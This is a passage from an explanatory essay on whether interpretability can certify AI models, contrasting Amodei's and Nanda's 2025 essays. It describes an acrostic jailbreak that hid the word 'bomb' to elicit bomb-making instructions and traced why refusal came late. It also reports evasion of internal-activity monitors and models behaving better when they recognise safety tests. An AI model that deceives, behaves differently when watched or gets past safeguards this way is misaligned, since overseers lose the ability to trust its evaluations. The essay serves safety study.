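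Such methods might eventually help certify a whole model's tendencies as well as single outputs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares the aim to a brain scan that could reveal a tendency to deceive or a weakness that attackers could exploit. He sets a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also mentions an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

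In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues against relying on interpretability alone to detect deception. Current tools reconstruct a network's activity imperfectly and leave part of it unexplained, so researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it in the part they can't read. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, since a capable model might recognise a test and behave well during it. He therefore recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

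In their essays, Amodei hopes to find most problems, and Nanda denies that anyone will be able to rule them all out. Both could be right. If one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and a scan detects 90% of flaws with no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 1.1%. That is useful evidence, but it isn't enough for a certificate if the flaw could be catastrophic.

The figure also holds only if flaws don't change in response to the scan. If developers keep retraining a model until the scan finds no flaws, they may remove the flaws or merely move them to where the scan can't detect them. Researchers have found that attackers can sometimes evade monitors that read a model's internal activity.

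### A partly explained jailbreak

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses such tools to study an output manipulated by a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words, then asked the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model began to comply, then refused partway through its answer.

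To find out why, the researchers built a replacement model that imitates the original using millions of features, many of which people can interpret. They drew a graph of how these features influenced one another and checked parts of it by changing features in the original model. The graph suggested that the model had produced the letters through separate paths without ever combining them internally into the concept of a bomb. It therefore didn't detect that the request was dangerous until the word was in its answer. Even then, its tendency to finish a grammatical sentence kept it from refusing until it could start a new one.

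The graph gives a much better causal account than a map of the prompt would. A map could mark the words that hid the letters, but the graph also suggests why the safety training didn't take effect in time, which gives developers something to fix.

The explanation is also partial. The graph describes the replacement model, which doesn't match the original exactly. The graph also doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Tracing even a short prompt took hours of human work. A method like this can help people investigate a known failure, but it can't yet check every output of a system with millions of users.

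Anthropic has used related methods when deciding whether to release a model. According to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), a report published with the model, researchers were concerned that the model often recognised safety tests as tests. They suppressed the internal patterns associated with that recognition and reran some of the tests. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, so the original results had probably made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026) also presents internal evidence of this kind alongside behavioural tests, as one part of a wider assessment.

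That is close to the role Nanda recommends, but the developer still chooses the tools, the settings and the cases to publish, much as the bank does in Bordt and colleagues' argument. An outside examiner who can only send prompts to a model can repeat many of the behavioural tests. Repeating the internal tests requires the model's weights, which companies that sell access to their best models rarely give to outsiders.
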